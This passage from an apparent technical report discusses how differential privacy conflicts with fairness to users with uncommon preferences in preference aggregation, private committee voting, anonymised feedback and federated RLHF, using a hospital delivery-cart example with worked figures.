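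A better way of adding noise can't remove the conflict. Suppose timetable X is worth 1 to 19 users and 0 to a nurse in Dialysis, while timetable Y is worth 0.6 to everyone. The minimum rule picks Y. If X were also worth 1 to the nurse, the rule would pick X. Only her report differs between the two cases, so a private method must choose Y with similar probability in both. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, it picks the wrong timetable at least 27% of the time in at least one of the cases. The average favours X in both cases, so the hospital can follow it here without responding to her report.

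Joint differential privacy doesn't help with the timetable, because everyone sees it. It does let the cart follow her unusual preference when it makes a delivery for her alone, if nobody else sees the trip.

An uncommon preference is easier to accommodate when several people share it. If ten people do, changing all ten reports can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, when ε = 1. The hospital could therefore count how many users a timetable serves badly, instead of measuring how badly it serves the worst-off user. One report changes that count by at most 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 4.9 would hide one unhappy user among 200, but it would not hide thirty.

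#### The same conflict in voting

*Differentially Private Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for private voting, in elections where voters approve any number of candidates and the rule picks k winners. A fairness condition called *justified representation* requires that whenever a group of at least 1/k of the voters all approve of the same candidate, at least one of them approves of a winner.

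For example, suppose 20 staff are choosing four delivery times from eight. The condition protects any five who agree on a time. Five people want only 6 o'clock and four want only 22 o'clock. If one person switches from 6 o'clock to 22 o'clock, the second group gains the protection and the first loses it. A private rule can't respond sharply to one person's switch.

Li and colleagues prove that no private rule can always satisfy the condition. They also show that, in the worst case, no private rule can guarantee that each fair set of winners is more than e^ε times as likely as each unfair one, which is 2.7 times for ε = 1. A version of randomised response achieves e^(ε/2), which is 1.6 times for the same ε. The worst case is a group exactly at the threshold, so a much larger group may do better.

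Privacy can also create trade-offs between fairness conditions. *Trading Off Voting Axioms for Privacy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies several standard conditions for elections with one winner. A rule without privacy can satisfy all of them at once, but a private rule can't satisfy them all as well as it could satisfy each one alone.

#### Small groups have less data

Averaging preferences can serve people with uncommon preferences poorly even when no noise is added for privacy. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds in a controlled setting that averaging consistently serves minority groups worse. Maximising the value for the worst-off group instead doesn't fully solve this. In *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), a method that does so served the minority less well as its share of the data shrank, because the method's estimate of the minority's preferences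 got worse.

Flipping answers makes the shortage worse. Suppose the Dialysis ward provides 50 of 1,000 answers, and 80% of answers in every ward favour the option that suits that ward best. Without flips, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points for Dialysis and 1.3 for the other wards together. Flipping with ε = 1 raises these to 14.7 and 3.4. Both errors become 2.6 times as large, but only Dialysis's preference becomes hard to distinguish from an even split. *SharedRep-RLHF* reduces the need for data by learning traits that the groups share, which might also help here.

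This work provides little direct evidence on whether privacy protections disadvantage some users more than others. Wu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Cho and Sun all report overall scores, which don't show which users were most disadvantaged. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, discusses privacy and fairness as separate open problems. Cho and Sun leave the case of users with different preferences to future work.

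### Removing names

A hospital might prefer to delete names from the comparisons and leave the answers accurate, as the P3L method did. But the rest of a record can still identify the person. Cho and Sun give the example of a question from a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease. The question contains no name, but few people fit the description.

An uncommon preference can identify the person who reports it, even without a name. If only the laboratory technician cares about shaking, then an anonymous request for a smooth ride is hers. Removing names therefore least protects the people with the most uncommon preferences.

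If the hospital publishes the list of answers, the release isn't differentially private, because it involves no randomness. Changing one answer always changes the list, so the probability of publishing the original list falls from 1 to 0. Differential privacy rules this out for any finite ε unless δ is 1.

Deleting names also makes some better protections harder. To limit the combined influence of one nurse's answers, the hospital has to know which answers are hers. It also has to tell users or groups apart to find out who is worst off. Replacing each name with a random code would allow both, but anyone who worked out which code was hers could identify all her answers.

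### Keeping feedback on users' devices

In *federated learning*, people's data stay on their devices. *FedRLHF* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to human feedback. The server sends a shared policy to every device. Each device improves its copy using its user's feedback and sends back only the change to the policy, and the server averages these changes. Because the server doesn't store the ratings, someone who breaks into it can't steal them from there.

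But the changes depend on the ratings and can reveal them. For example, a simple reward model might have weights for speed, quiet and safety, all starting at 0. A nurse compares the fast trip, with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, with the back corridor, at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. If she prefers the back corridor, an update with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by −0.02, +0.025 and +0.015. If she prefers the fast trip, all three signs flip. A server with a record of which trips she compared can therefore infer her answer from the sign of any one change.

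FedRLHF sends changes to a policy rather than to reward weights, so inferring a person's preferences from them is less direct. Each device learns from a random sample of actions, which adds some randomness to the changes, but the method doesn't set the amount of randomness to hide the feedback. Fan and colleagues say that applications needing formal guarantees could add differential privacy.

The averaging also gives each of 20 devices a weight of 5%, so someone with an uncommon preference has little effect on the shared policy. However, a device can keep its own adapted copy of the policy, so it could serve that person's preference without sending the preference to the server.

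To make the shared part differentially private, each device could limit the size of its change and add noise to it before sending. Much less noise would be enough if users trusted the server to add it to the average, or if cryptography revealed only the total to the server.
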